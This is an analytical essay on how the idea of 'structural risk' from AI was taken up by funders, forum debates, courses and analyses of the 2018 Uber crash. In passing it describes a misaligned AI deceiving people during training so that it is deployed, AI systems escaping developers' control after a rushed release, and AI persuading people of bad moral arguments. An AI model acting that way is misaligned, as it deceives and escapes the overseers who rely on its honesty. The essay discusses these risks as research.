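On 11 June 2026, Google DeepMind announced a larger call in *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), offering up to $10 million for technical research on the risks that arise when many AI agents interact. Applicants could ask for up to $300,000 or up to $1 million, depending on the tier. The partners were Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the British research agency ARIA, with support from Google.org. Delaney and colleagues had doubted that this topic would progress quickly without outside support, which a charity and a government agency were now providing alongside an AI company.

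The call is linked to Dafoe, one of the scheme's inventors, because the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* cites his 2021 paper with colleagues on the opportunities for cooperation. But according to Technion's *Schmidt Sciences* (2026), the funders were inspired by three recent papers, the first of them Google DeepMind's *Distributional AGI Safety*.

Most funding calls for technical safety research in the same period were larger. Coefficient Giving offered $40 million in 2025. The AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which pools money from several governments and companies, gave £27 million to 60 projects (Cummings, *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects*, March 2026). The average was £450,000 per project, more than twice the maximum grant for a systemic safety project.

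| Programme | Date | Money | Awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic safety, AI Security Institute | Opened October 2024 | £4 million at first | 20, up to £200,000 each |
| Power concentration, Future of Life Institute | Reviews in July and October 2024 | Up to $4 million | 13 |
| Multi-agent safety, Google DeepMind and partners | Opened June 2026 | Up to $10 million | Up to $1 million each |
| Technical safety, Coefficient Giving | 2025 | $40 million | Not given |
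| Alignment Project, AI Security Institute and partners | Announced March 2026 | £27 million | 60 |

These are only the programmes that announced a theme, and a funder can support structural work without a special call. Foundations outside the AI safety field also pay for work on AI's effects on society. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists recipients that work on civil rights, labour, climate and government, many of which received $500,000. This somewhat supports Karnofsky's view that such effects were less neglected. But a grant for civil rights advocacy may do little about the pressure on AI developers to cut corners.

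### Twenty systemic safety grants, sorted by cause

The British programme has published the most complete list of awards. The AI Security Institute's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced* gives every project's title and briefly describes the areas the projects cover. The table below sorts the projects by the cause of harm each seems to address. A project counts as structural if the harm comes from how several people, organisations or AI systems interact, and as unclear if its title and description fit more than one heading or do not identify a cause.

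| Cause | Number | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Accident or misalignment | 7 | Agents that operate computers; learning from AI incidents; language models in clinics; AI in court decisions; AI at high-hazard sites; AI facing hard choices; synthetic data for self-driving cars |
| Misuse | 4 | Disinformation during security incidents; tools for checking information; confidential processing of data; finding where people are from photographs |
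| Structural | 3 | Agents in competitive and cooperative games; agents in telecom networks; cooperation among generative agents |
| Unclear | 6 | Guidance for investors; AI in the public sector; skills of people who work with automated machines; workplace capabilities against systemic risks; smart wearables; accountability in "Artificial Intelligence Navigation" |

Several of these classifications are debatable. Gina Neff's project on workplace capabilities mentions systemic risks in its title. It is structural if it changes employers' incentives by giving workers more power to resist unsafe uses of AI, but it is accident prevention if it trains them to spot faulty systems. Smart wearables are also hard to classify. Zwetsloot and Dafoe listed the erosion of privacy as structural, and a person who refuses to wear a recording device is still surrounded by people who do, but using such a device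 to spy on a colleague is misuse. Carl Macrae's project on investigating incidents is in the first row because it deals with failures, though a shared system for learning from them would also be a new institution.

Even the three structural projects might not meet the 2019 article's counterfactual test, under which a risk is structural if changing one actor's behavior would do little to prevent the harm. The institute wanted to know whether competition or collusion could emerge among AI agents without their designers intending it. If two pricing agents learn to keep prices high, the collusion is not structural in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense, because making one agent undercut the other ends it. A thousand agents overloading a shared network would be a structural problem, because restraining one of them changes almost nothing.

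Even if all six unclear projects were structural, the total would be nine out of 20, less than half of a programme devoted to systemic risk. None of the titles mentions a race between AI companies or between countries.

The count is low because the institute uses "systemic" to describe where harm is felt more than what causes it. In its work on dangerous capabilities, the institute tests whether a model can help with a cyberattack, and in its work on systemic safety, it examines whether critical infrastructure would withstand one. Both address the same misuse risk. Misuse projects could also apply to the institute's separate £5 million Challenge Fund for research on security and misuse.

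### Why governance money is not all structural money

Governance is a kind of remedy that can address several causes of risk, including structural ones. Governance grants therefore can't all be counted as structural, or technical grants all as something else. That count would be much easier, and the figures for it might exist, since Muehlhauser later wrote in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* that Open Philanthropy in practice split its AI grants into alignment and governance.

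Funding for governance can address misuse risks, as it did in Muehlhauser's own model of successful governance. In 1991 two American foundations paid experts to study what might happen to nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union broke up. Their report influenced the Nunn-Lugar Act, under which the United States helped former Soviet states dismantle more than 7,600 warheads by 2013. The fear was that terrorists or hostile states would obtain the weapons.

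The AI grants are just as mixed. Muehlhauser defined AI governance as the norms, policies, laws, politics and institutions that affect what AI does to society. Open Philanthropy's governance grants paid for reports on how to gain confidence that advanced AI systems will work reliably, which is accident prevention. They also supported CSET, partly for advice on technological competition between great powers, which is closer to structural risk. But CSET later published Arnold and Toner's brief on accidents, so its $55 million grant cannot be classed wholly as accident or structural work. Coefficient Giving's more recent call for governance proposals, which closed in January 2026, gave misuse and loss of control as its examples of risk, according to Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*.

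Some technical grants should count as work on structural causes. The $10 million call of June 2026 is for technical research, but some of the problems it covers come from the way agents belonging to different owners interact. Governance work can also be aimed at misuse instead of structural causes, as with a law that requires each company to test its models for help with biological weapons.

Nobody seems to have counted how many grants from the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, went to work on structural causes. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates that Coefficient Giving made 226 public AI safety grants in 2025, worth about $400 million. A scholarly chapter, *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, describes philanthropy in this field as "unusually focused on technical, rather than social issues". This suggests that the structural share is small, but it doesn't show how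 small, because technical and structural work overlap.

A funder who accepts that structural causes matter might still hesitate to pay for remedies because, as Muehlhauser pointed out, it can be hard to tell whether a policy would help or harm. Stricter rules in the United States and Europe might make catastrophe less likely, or they might give an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. He gave the example of a $1 million project with a 40 per cent chance of doing 100 units of good and a 60 per cent chance of doing nothing, which is worth 40 units on average. If the project instead had a 30 per cent chance of doing nothing and a 30 per cent chance of doing 100 units of harm, the average would drop to 10, and a funder with other options would probably fund something else. Grants against racing are especially prone to this problem because their effect depends on how the other competitors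 respond.

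## What community forums and courses did with the scheme

Much of the contact between technical researchers, governance researchers and funders takes place on public discussion sites. LessWrong hosts long arguments about AI and many other subjects, the Alignment Forum hosts the more technical arguments about AI, and the Effective Altruism Forum has more readers who work on policy or give money away. Threads on these sites show how technical readers reacted when someone raised structural risk.

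Dafoe (2019) took the idea beyond Lawfare's readers in slides that the Future of Life Institute published. One slide, titled "Structural Risks from Artificial Intelligence", listed only accidents and misuse, and the next added "structural sources of risk". He also listed safety and alignment, which most engineers would have called technical problems, as political challenges alongside privacy and fairness. He noted that competition, especially between great powers, made many of these challenges worse.

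### A dispute over what "AI risk" means

Rohin Shah, who later co-wrote Google DeepMind's paper on AGI safety, used to run the Alignment Newsletter, which summarised research for people in the field. Issue 80 covered interviews with Shah, Paul Christiano, Robin Hanson and Adam Gleave, who were all fairly optimistic that someone would solve AI safety without special effort. Readers were arguing in the issue's comments in January 2020.

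Shah was optimistic partly because he expected each developer to choose caution over racing. He thought that racing a little faster would give a developer a little more control over the future but also add a little to the risk of extinction, which was a bad trade for the developer as well as for everyone else. This comes close to denying the structural argument, under which sensible people end up taking risks that none of them wanted.

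The disagreement depends on how bad it is to lose. Suppose two laboratories are level, and each values winning at 100, losing to the other at 80 and extinction at zero. If both are cautious, each has an even chance of winning, so its expected value is 90. If one races, its chance of winning rises to 60 per cent provided everyone survives, but it adds a 5 per cent chance of extinction. Its expected value falls to 87.4, so it does better to be cautious, as Shah thought.

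If losing is worth only 20, perhaps because the winner would dominate the loser, two cautious laboratories can expect 60 each, but one that races alone can expect 64.6. If both race, their chances of winning are even again, the chance of extinction is 10 per cent, and each can expect 54. If only one of them then stops, it can expect 49.4, so neither gains by stopping alone. Shah recognised that his argument had limits of this kind. He would have worried more if racing a little brought a decisive advantage, or if some developers did not believe in the danger.

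Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to LessWrong, made a structural argument in the comments without calling it structural. He compared AI companies to energy producers, many of whom had played down the warning signs about their products. He argued that AI would also bring large profits to its makers and obvious benefits to the public, so people might tolerate some early disasters. Shah replied that climate change does little personal harm to the heads of energy companies, whereas an AI catastrophe would affect everyone. Dai pointed out that some catastrophes would ruin the long-term future without killing anyone alive today. Shah agreed that those were more likely, other things being equal, because people would care less about preventing them.

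Later in the same thread, Matthew Barnett wanted to reserve the phrase "AI risk" for accidental technical risk. He feared that a wider meaning would turn the phrase into a buzzword, encourage journalists to write about the Terminator, and make machine learning researchers distrust the people who used it. Dai objected that an early definition had covered any extinction caused by AI, and compared Barnett's proposal to defining "apple" as "red apple".

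Dai quoted Zwetsloot and Dafoe's 2019 article to show that people already counted intentional harm as AI risk. In the quoted sentence, they called the division into misuse and accidents a prevailing approach. They wrote it to introduce their criticism of that division, but Dai used it as evidence of how people spoke and did not take up their third category, structural risk. This counts as a citation of the article, but it did more to confirm the two-part division than to replace it.

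Dai thought the two headings left out a large grey area between them, in which an AI system persuades people of a bad moral argument and they then order it to do terrible things. In such cases the cause lies partly in the technology and partly in human nature. Barnett said Dai had mostly convinced him, mainly with the historical point about the phrase, though he still had doubts about using it for every kind of risk.

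Shah thought Barnett's meaning was already the usual one. All four interviewees had taken a question about AI risk to be about technical accidents in which a system works against people. This fits the confinement view, but four people are a small sample, and Dai suspected the wording of the question had steered them. Christiano said he had talked almost entirely about alignment because that was what he worked on, which fits the division-of-labour view better.

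Shah also mentioned that in the previous week he had become less optimistic about overcoming race dynamics, mostly after talking to people at GovAI and its parent institute. He was not sure how much to change his mind. Governance researchers had still influenced a technical researcher on a structural question, through conversations that would not show up in citation counts.

### Dafoe's case to effective altruists

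Later in 2020, Dafoe argued in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that structural risk deserved attention. Many of the forum's readers cared most about existential risk, and the Lawfare article had given them little reason to count job losses or monopoly among their concerns. Dafoe therefore linked structural causes to existential catastrophe.

He contrasted two pictures of advanced AI, one as a single superintelligent agent and the other as an ecology of systems or a general-purpose technology like electricity. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* later drew the same contrast, in 2022. People who start from the single agent tend to look for someone who could have prevented the disaster just before it happened. His example of a structural cause was the combustion engine, which contributed to urban sprawl, fast armoured warfare, strategic bombing and climate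 change. It is hard to blame any one person or group for these effects, or to find a late moment when someone could have stopped them.

The essay also used the idea of an existential risk factor, a condition that makes a catastrophe more likely without causing it directly. Dafoe compared this to smoking, because someone who wants fewer deaths from cancer may do more good by discouraging smoking than by investing in chemotherapy. Similarly, a war between great powers or a decline in democratic debate might not kill everyone, but could leave governments unable to deal with dangerous AI. This gave forum readers a reason to care about structural causes even if they thought a misaligned system would be the direct cause of a catastrophe.

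One reader challenged the claim that competition makes developers cut corners. Buyers often pay more for safety, the reader argued, and makers of cars and baby products advertise it. When Ford offered seat belts as a $27 option, only 2 per cent of its buyers chose them, so carmakers who left them out were giving customers what they wanted. On this view, competition leads to too little safety only where the harm falls on people outside the sale, as with unsafe AI, which could harm everyone.

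Dafoe replied that he meant the part of safety that does not help a developer win. A developer gives up more of it when a little extra effort would change its chance of winning more. A developer far ahead or far behind gains almost nothing from extra effort, so it has little reason to sacrifice safety. When competitors are level, a small effort can decide the result, so each gives up more. He added that this can happen even when the danger falls only on the competitor who accepts it, although harm to outsiders can make it much worse. Unlike the Lawfare article, his reply includes a prediction that researchers could check, namely that developers should cut more corners in a close race than in one with a clear leader.

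The comments also suggest how some readers thought the work was divided. One guessed that AI governance meant all the non-technical work that AI risk requires. Another replied that this was close to a favourite definition, though perhaps an unsatisfying one because it was negative. If governance is whatever engineers do not do, structural risk belongs to governance, and an engineer can accept the idea of structural risk without having a duty to work on it.

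The essay reached technical readers in the year it was published, when Shah summarised it and a related podcast in issue 118 of the Alignment Newsletter, which many of them read for other reasons. Shah compared the risks it described with the more familiar worry that an AI system will not try to do what its operators want.

### Krueger's attack on the two headings

Zwetsloot and Dafoe had asked readers to add a structural perspective to those of accident and misuse. In January 2023 Krueger went further in a short post on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. He argued that the large majority of existential risk from AI was structural, "like climate change", and that contrasting accident with misuse did harm.

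Krueger expected companies to deploy AI recklessly because they would not suffer most of the damage if it went wrong, and he considered this normal for any unregulated technology that can harm outsiders. He argued that calling the resulting disaster an accident would suggest that nobody could have foreseen it, and so excuse the people responsible, while calling it misuse would suggest that someone wanted to destroy the world. Hardly anyone wants that, he argued, but most people are selfish enough to accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves.

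He did not mean that misaligned AI was a lesser worry. Structural risk, he wrote, could also involve an out-of-control system. A company might release a system to beat a competitor and then lose control of it, and both misalignment and structure would have contributed to the disaster. He thought even the stories told by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning about misaligned AI, were full of races and of teams that talked themselves into cutting corners.

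Krueger recommended a forum post that clarified structural risk, rather than the 2019 article, as an introduction to the subject, so a count of the article's citations would not include him.

The highest-scoring reply came from John Wentworth, an alignment researcher. He associated "accident" with a painfully obvious risk that nobody had dealt with, since industrial accidents usually happen that way. Shah made a similar point about the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which people call accidents while still blaming Boeing. He thought "structural" was more likely to excuse people, because it suggests that the fault lay in the structure rather than with any particular person or organisation.

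Krueger admitted this was a good point, but he still thought that talk of accidents would lead people to ask only that developers be more careful, when incentives would keep pushing developers to be less careful. Shah was concerned with who deserves blame and Krueger with what would prevent the harm, and the answers can differ. A company can be to blame for releasing an untested system even if a competitor would have released a similar one a month later. Blaming the company might be fair, but would not make the next release safer unless it changed what companies expect to gain.

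Sebastian Farquhar, who later worked on the Google DeepMind paper with Shah, thought that Wentworth and Krueger did not really disagree. He understood Krueger to mean that much of the danger might come from events that people cause through negligence but do not intend, which would fall between accident and misuse. These events would form a third group, but Farquhar defined it by the developer's fault, whereas the 2019 article's test was whether a change in one agent's behaviour would make much difference.

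Rob Bensinger defended the distinction, arguing that when an AI system does something terrible, its developers either intended it or did not. He would call it an accident if someone tried to become a dictator with AI but could not control it, because that person's wishes would no longer matter. He also opposed another commenter's suggestion to replace "accident" with "recklessness", because machine learning researchers who did not feel reckless would conclude that the warning was not about them. He did object that "accident" sounded minor, as if destroying a universe were like breaking a plate.

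Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, wanted to keep the distinction for teaching. He said that newcomers often assume a warning about AI killing everyone is about someone who wants it to, even after he has told them many times that he means a system nobody can control. The word "accident" helps him correct them. Krueger agreed that the word had probably been useful for this purpose in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. But he thought newcomers who heard only about accidents would picture science fiction or dull engineering faults, and that more of them would find the story about incentives plausible.

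Byrnes came up with his own example of a case that neither "accident" nor "misuse" covered. Two countries at war each use advanced AI to help them win, and together the two systems kill everyone. Byrnes did not call this an accident, because each system did the kind of thing its generals wanted, but he did not think the generals had to be bad actors either. He concluded that accident and misuse were not a good pair of alternatives for existential risk from AI. The Lawfare article makes a very similar argument.

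Krueger and Byrnes still disagreed about what to do. Byrnes had drawn a chart in which people first work out instructions for building a safe AGI, and everyone then has to follow them. Krueger objected that the chart separated following the instructions from coordination, when people fail to follow such instructions largely because they are competing. He also thought it would be easier to get everyone to agree never to build AGI than to agree to wait until it was safe. Byrnes accepted that following the instructions depended on coordination, but he doubted that anyone could put off AGI forever. If they couldn't, someone would eventually need the instructions.

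David Johnston argued that solving the alignment problem would deal with accidents but not with structural risk. To reduce structural risk, he thought it more important to find out which actions are dangerous and stop people from taking them than to find new ways of getting impressive work out of AI. Few others in the thread discussed this conclusion, and he was unsure of his argument and called it crude. If it is right, technical researchers still have work to do on structural risk, because finding out which systems are dangerous requires experiments.

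The forum also had older words for some of this. One commenter suggested "inadequate equilibrium", Yudkowsky's term for a bad situation that nobody can fix by acting alone. Krueger rejected it as insider jargon. Another commenter blamed "Moloch", a nickname on these sites for competition that makes everyone worse off. LessWrong readers were familiar with such words and did not need the 2019 article to recognise the problem. This supports part of the relabelling view and helps to explain why a new name did not impress them much.

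The argument over the name continued in May 2023, less than four months after the post appeared, when someone proposed elsewhere on the same site that people should start calling the risk from unaligned AI a type of accident risk. A commenter replied with a link to Krueger's post.

### Courses as a route to technical readers

Scott Emmons, another later co-author of the Google DeepMind paper, asked under Krueger's post where the term "structural" came from. The literature he knew, such as work on system safety, used "systemic". A commenter called mic replied that they had first seen the term in the Lawfare article, which was part of the curriculum of the AGI Safety Fundamentals course. This is a small piece of evidence that the article reached a technical discussion through a reading list.

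Richard Ngo designed that course mainly for people with technical backgrounds. By late 2021 a single intake had around 150 participants, who met in small groups for eight weeks. The last week's reading was about AI governance and opened with Dafoe's 2020 forum essay. That week's outline covered three other readings, none of them the Lawfare article, so mic may have found it among the optional readings or in another edition. Either way, participants who did the reading encountered structural risk at the end of a course that was mostly about other subjects.

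Governance later received less space. Ngo's *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum*, which a 2023 version replaced, combined it with careers advice and agent foundations (mathematical work on how AI agents reason). He asked participants to prepare for about two hours a week. If the three subjects shared that time equally, governance had about 40 minutes.

The same edition had a natural place for structural causes in its third week, on how misaligned AI might lead to catastrophe. Ngo asked there why anyone would deploy a misaligned system. His main answer was that the system would deceive people during training, so they would not know it was misaligned. Competition is another possible answer, since it might lead people to deploy a system they know is dangerous. A student who learned only the first answer would look for better ways to detect deception, and might not ask who would act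 on the results.

A separate curriculum covered governance. The Centre for Effective Altruism (2023) listed the two curricula side by side and described the governance one as preparation for research or policy work. Separate courses allow more depth in each subject, but they also lead people to choose one before they have read much about the other. The division of labour is therefore partly a result of how the field trains newcomers.

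The current courses at one American university look similar. The outline for MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), an eight-week reading group, includes outer alignment (giving a system the right goal), inner alignment (making sure it learns that goal), threat models, technical approaches and the policy landscape. The summer edition, MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), has the same description. Neither description uses accidents, misuse and structure as headings, though the policy readings may well discuss competition.

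The Center for AI Safety's textbook for another course, *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, gives structural causes much more room. It opens with much the same dangers as Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside's 2023 overview, including races between developers. It also teaches game theory, complex systems and international relations, the kinds of knowledge that Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted to bring into the field. A student who finishes it should be able to explain why two careful companies might both take risks, without having seen "structural risk" used as a category name. Of the evidence from the courses, this textbook best supports the relabelling view.

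Even so, the short introduction on the welcome page of the *AI Safety, Ethics and Society Course* (2024), the online course based on the book, lists only large-scale accidents, misuse and loss of control. Someone who read only that page would conclude that the course leaves out structural causes.

The same caution applies at Oxford, where Dafoe worked when the scheme appeared. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative introduces AI's risks as unintended consequences and deliberate misuse, which repeats the two-part division. But it also describes its subject as the social and political challenges of advanced AI, and it offers doctoral studentships in technical AI governance to train people who can connect the two fields. A student on that programme might study how one country could check that another is keeping an agreement about AI. Such work needs engineering and bears directly on structural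 risk, so the studentships may matter more to the idea of structural risk than the introduction's wording does.

Governance reading lists still include Dafoe's own writing, so governance students learn the argument from one of the people who made it. A course for an autumn 2025 intake used a reformatted copy of Dafoe (2022), a handbook chapter that begins with AI as a general-purpose technology and ends its main discussion with how competition erodes values. Both subjects come from his forum essay. Alignment students more often learn parts of the argument under other names.

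### Later posts, and what scores can show

A later post on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that structural risk was still neglected. Its writer was considering a career in AI governance and wrote the post partly to test their aptitude. The post relied mainly on an analogy with William Jevons, an economist who warned in 1865 that Britain would eventually use up the coal it depended on. Jevons was right about much of what followed, but he did not foresee the oil boom, or the climate change and oil-dependent states that arose because the world kept finding fuel to burn. The writer feared that misuse and misalignment might be like the coal shortage, an obvious first problem that distracts people from later ones.

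The analogy shows that a forecaster can worry about the wrong thing, but not that people who worry about misalignment are doing so. If misaligned AI killed everyone, there would be no later problems to study. The writer also conceded that structural risks might be too hard to predict, or too hard to prevent even if predicted.

The post was more specific than most about what to do next. It proposed that researchers track three AI abilities with large economic and strategic value: persuasion, research and development, and strategic planning. They could, for example, use data to investigate one of the 2019 article's questions by measuring how quickly the arms industry adopts automated research, then studying whether better missiles or missile defences would upset the balance between nuclear powers.

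Other late mentions use the scheme more loosely. One commenter on an analysis of AI governance strategies grouped misuse and structural risks together, separate from loss of control. A reader of Dafoe's 2020 essay accepted all three headings and proposed a fourth, "probing risk", for the danger of deploying AI without having decided what it is for. The Effective Altruism Forum also carried a summary of *Allan Dafoe on why technology is unstoppable*, an interview by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Dafoe argued that people who want to influence history should work where they can have a lasting effect, and should not rely on a naive idea of what is possible. He was still thinking in terms of structure and agency, but that is different from asking people to sort risks under three headings. Forum posts from 2025 and 2026 that sort risks this way seem to be rare, but nobody has searched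 all the posts from those years.

Scores on LessWrong are another way to judge how readers received the idea. Readers can vote on whether a comment is worth reading and, separately, on whether they agree with it. Krueger's post scored 34, only slightly more than Wentworth's reply.

| Comment under Krueger's post | Score | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Wentworth: accidents are often obvious risks that nobody dealt with | 30 | 17 |
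| Shah: "accident" can assign more blame than "structural" | 20 | 17 |
| Byrnes: newcomers need a word for harm that nobody wanted | 17 | 15 |
| mic: the term appears in the 2019 article | 9 | 6 |
| Byrnes, later: accident and misuse are a poor pair of alternatives | 6 | 0 |
| Krueger: the distinction is hardly ever useful | 2 | −12 |

The readers who voted clearly wanted to keep the distinction between accident and misuse. This partly supports Krueger's complaint that the safety community was unreceptive, but they rejected his claim about those two words. Someone could agree with Wentworth about industrial accidents and also believe that competition is the main reason AI is dangerous. Byrnes's later comment came closest to accepting the case for a third heading. Its agreement score is zero, which could mean that nobody voted on it or that the votes cancelled out.

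The scores do not show how many people voted either, because LessWrong gives more weight to the votes of users with a better record on the site. They also combine the votes of technical researchers with those of other readers. The comments have names attached, but the 41 under Krueger's post came from only 19 people, and he and Byrnes wrote 15 of them, so the thread reflects the views of a few people more than those of the field.

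The post on neglect had a score of 31, close to Krueger's, but only three comments. One recommended related research, one pointed out a broken link, and the third was a thank-you for the correction. A dispute about words is easier to join than a research programme, so the difference in comments may be weak evidence of which post persuaded more readers.

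## Whether "structural" names a category or a way of looking

A writer can adopt structural risk as a category, by putting risks in it, or as a perspective, by asking a certain question about any risk. Who counts as an adopter depends on which sense the count uses. Delaney and colleagues applied the perspective to AI companies' research without using the category, so a count of headings would miss them. OpenAI gave societal disruption its own heading but left out the pressures on developers, so a count of people who asked about developers' incentives would miss it.

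### Structure as a perspective

Sam Clarke, who had led the 2020 survey of safety and governance researchers, published *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* on the Effective Altruism Forum on 18 January 2022. Clarke wrote it with Jess Whittlestone and took many of its points from a talk by Zwetsloot. Clarke and Whittlestone had noticed forum writers using "structural risk" for somewhat different ideas, and had become confused about where the category ended.

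They answered that structure is "first and foremost" a perspective, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe had presented it. They added a reason for looking at the slope rather than the hiker when thinking about avalanches. Many hikers might set one off, and a safety plan that depends on hikers' behaviour has to stop every one of them. They thought this was essentially what the researcher Andrew Critch called a "robust agent-agnostic process", roughly one that leads to the same result whoever takes part.

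Since anyone can look at any risk this way, Clarke and Whittlestone argued that it makes no sense to ask what proportion of existential risk from AI is structural without first defining a category. People can still sensibly ask how important structural causes are for a particular risk, or how much changing incentives would reduce it compared with other measures.

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a disaster is 10 per cent, that calmer competition alone would cut it to 4 per cent, and that better testing alone would cut it to 5 per cent. These reductions of six and five points add up to more than the original ten because either measure would prevent some of the same disasters. Those disasters are as much structural as accidental, so the risk can't be divided into structural and accidental shares. A funder can still compare the two reductions and ask what each would cost.

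Krueger later claimed that most existential risk from AI is structural, even though he recommended to his readers a post by Clarke and Whittlestone, who had warned against making this kind of claim without a definition.

Clarke and Whittlestone did think two groups of risks were worth naming. The first is AI risks with structural causes, with three examples: the Uber crash, misinformation spread using language models that researchers released partly for their reputations, and scenarios in which companies and armies gradually hand control to AI systems to avoid falling behind. The second is "non-AI" risks partly caused by AI, where the last step before the harm need not involve AI. Its five examples include nuclear instability, monopoly and the loss of privacy.

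These groups overlap with accidents and misuse, as Clarke and Whittlestone intended. They say only four of the eight examples could happen without anyone being malicious or incompetent. Limiting "structural" to risks that are neither accidents nor misuse would therefore exclude half the examples in the post that explains the term.

### Clarke's doubts and the grades of fault

In a comment below the post, Krueger objected to its description of the Uber crash as partly an accident. He found it hard to imagine that the engineers who disabled an emergency brake did not realise this would probably make the car less safe. He thought they had decided to put looking good ahead of safety, perhaps telling themselves they had no choice because their jobs were at risk. He still found the two groups valuable and hoped others would adopt them.

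Clarke agreed that the crash was not simply an accident, but by then had doubts about the categories and thought that talking about them mostly added "unnecessary/confusing abstraction". For Clarke, the important point was that things go wrong through malice, incompetence or incentives, often in a complicated mixture of all three. One could call a case structural if it was mostly due to incentives, but Clarke did not think it was clear what "mostly" meant.

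*Classifying sources of AI x-risk* (Clarke, August 2022), Clarke's next attempt at sorting the risks, did not use the three headings. It put misaligned, power-seeking AI on one branch and ways that AI could worsen other dangers on the others. Nuclear instability went under technologies that could cause extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, and the erosion of values by competition went under dystopias. Each had been on Dafoe's or Zwetsloot's list of structural effects, but Clarke now sorted risks by their outcome. One commenter suggested renaming the dystopia branch "long-term AI misuse", which would have classed an effect of competition as misuse. Clarke agreed with most of that commenter's suggestions.

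Krueger proposed a different replacement. He had recently learned that lawyers distinguish several grades of fault, and thought they made a good categorisation:

- intent, which is roughly misuse;
- oblique intent, where the harm is a known side effect;
- recklessness, where a person knows that there is a chance of the side effect;
- negligence, where the person should have known;
- accident, where nobody could have expected the person to know.

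Three of the five grades lie between misuse and accident, where Krueger thought most of the danger was. The list also addresses the complaint that calling harm an "accident" excuses too much, because only harm that a person could not have been expected to foresee counts as an accident.

But each grade describes what one party knew, not why that party went ahead or whether a competitor would have done the same. If two laboratories are both reckless because each fears the other, the law can grade them correctly without addressing that fear. In the 2019 railway example, it is hard to find anyone to grade. The grades are more useful as part of a remedy. A rule that makes every developer pay for reckless releases changes the incentives for all of them, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe counted legal liability among the ways to alter structural pressures.

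### Sorting risks by remedy

The best argument for keeping the categories is that they group risks with similar remedies. A commenter under Krueger's 2023 post used guns as an example. Mistaking a real gun for a prop calls for better safety procedures, a school shooting for better laws and security, and the use of guns in war for better international relations. The commenter agreed that these problems are all complex and that most AI risk is neither accident nor misuse, but still thought the distinctions helped people choose what to do. Krueger replied that they might help in some very limited contexts, but that AI is very unlike guns.

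Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind also divided their four areas by remedy, although they warned that the areas are not a categorisation. Dividing by remedy works well for misuse, where many different threats call for much the same control over who can use a system. It works less well for structural risks because, as the researchers said, each often needs its own approach. A treaty on nuclear weapons and a law against monopoly, for example, have little in common except that both have to bind several parties at once, which gives little guidance about what to do.

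*Risk Areas*, a page on the website for Shah and colleagues' paper, describes structural risks as harms from interactions among several agents "where no single agent is at fault". This changes the 2019 idea, which did not require everyone to be innocent.

### The Uber crash under the three headings

The official account of the crash is NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB, or National Transportation Safety Board, investigates transport accidents in the United States. It adopted its findings nine months after the Lawfare article appeared, so Zwetsloot and Dafoe were working from earlier reports. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. (Clarke and Whittlestone mistakenly called her a passenger.)

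Part of what happened clearly fits the accident heading. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian, labelling her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. At the speed it was travelling, the car needed almost three seconds to stop with the hardest braking the system allowed.

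Zwetsloot and Dafoe contrasted their explanation with early comments that blamed the car's "incredibly brittle" vision. They pointed out that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. The NTSB's timeline confirms this but also shows that the software misidentified what the sensors detected, so the early comments were partly right.

The braking is harder to call an accident, because much of it worked as designed. Uber had programmed the car to hold back emergency braking for one second while the system checked the hazard or the human operator took over. If a collision was by then unavoidable, the car would slow gradually instead of braking at full force to soften the impact. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking. According to the NTSB, Uber said it held back braking because false alarms would have caused extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. According to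 the Lawfare article, the engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make their car look bad beside competitors'. Both reasons could be true, but only the second involves competition.

Nobody used the car maliciously, which rules out misuse in Clarke and Whittlestone's sense. Misuse is more debatable under the 2019 article's wider meaning, use in an unethical manner, because the operator was streaming a television programme on her phone when she was supposed to be watching the road, and Uber was testing an unfinished system on public roads without adequate procedures for assessing the risk.

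The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the car. It also cited Uber's weak risk assessment, its poor oversight of operators and its lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Uber could check recordings of its operators but rarely did, and it had removed the second person from each car. The NTSB attributed these failings to an inadequate safety culture at Uber, and added that Arizona had not supervised such tests sufficiently.

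The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link in a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber, according to Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber’s 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019). IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019) reports that he described the failures of both the car and the operator as symptoms of a deeper problem. His view is close to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's complaint about analysts who look only at the last step. A critic on the website Visual Expert found it surprising that the NTSB had still named the operator as the probable cause and listed the company's failings as contributing factors.

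A bad safety culture differs from a bad incentive, though. The NTSB did not mention competitors, or the chief executive whom the engineers wanted to impress, in its list of findings, so the list supports the organisational part of the 2019 account better than the market part. Other schemes differ on where culture belongs. *Risk Areas* lists it as a driver of structural risk, whereas Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside put poor safety culture under organisational risks, whose cause they classed as accidental.

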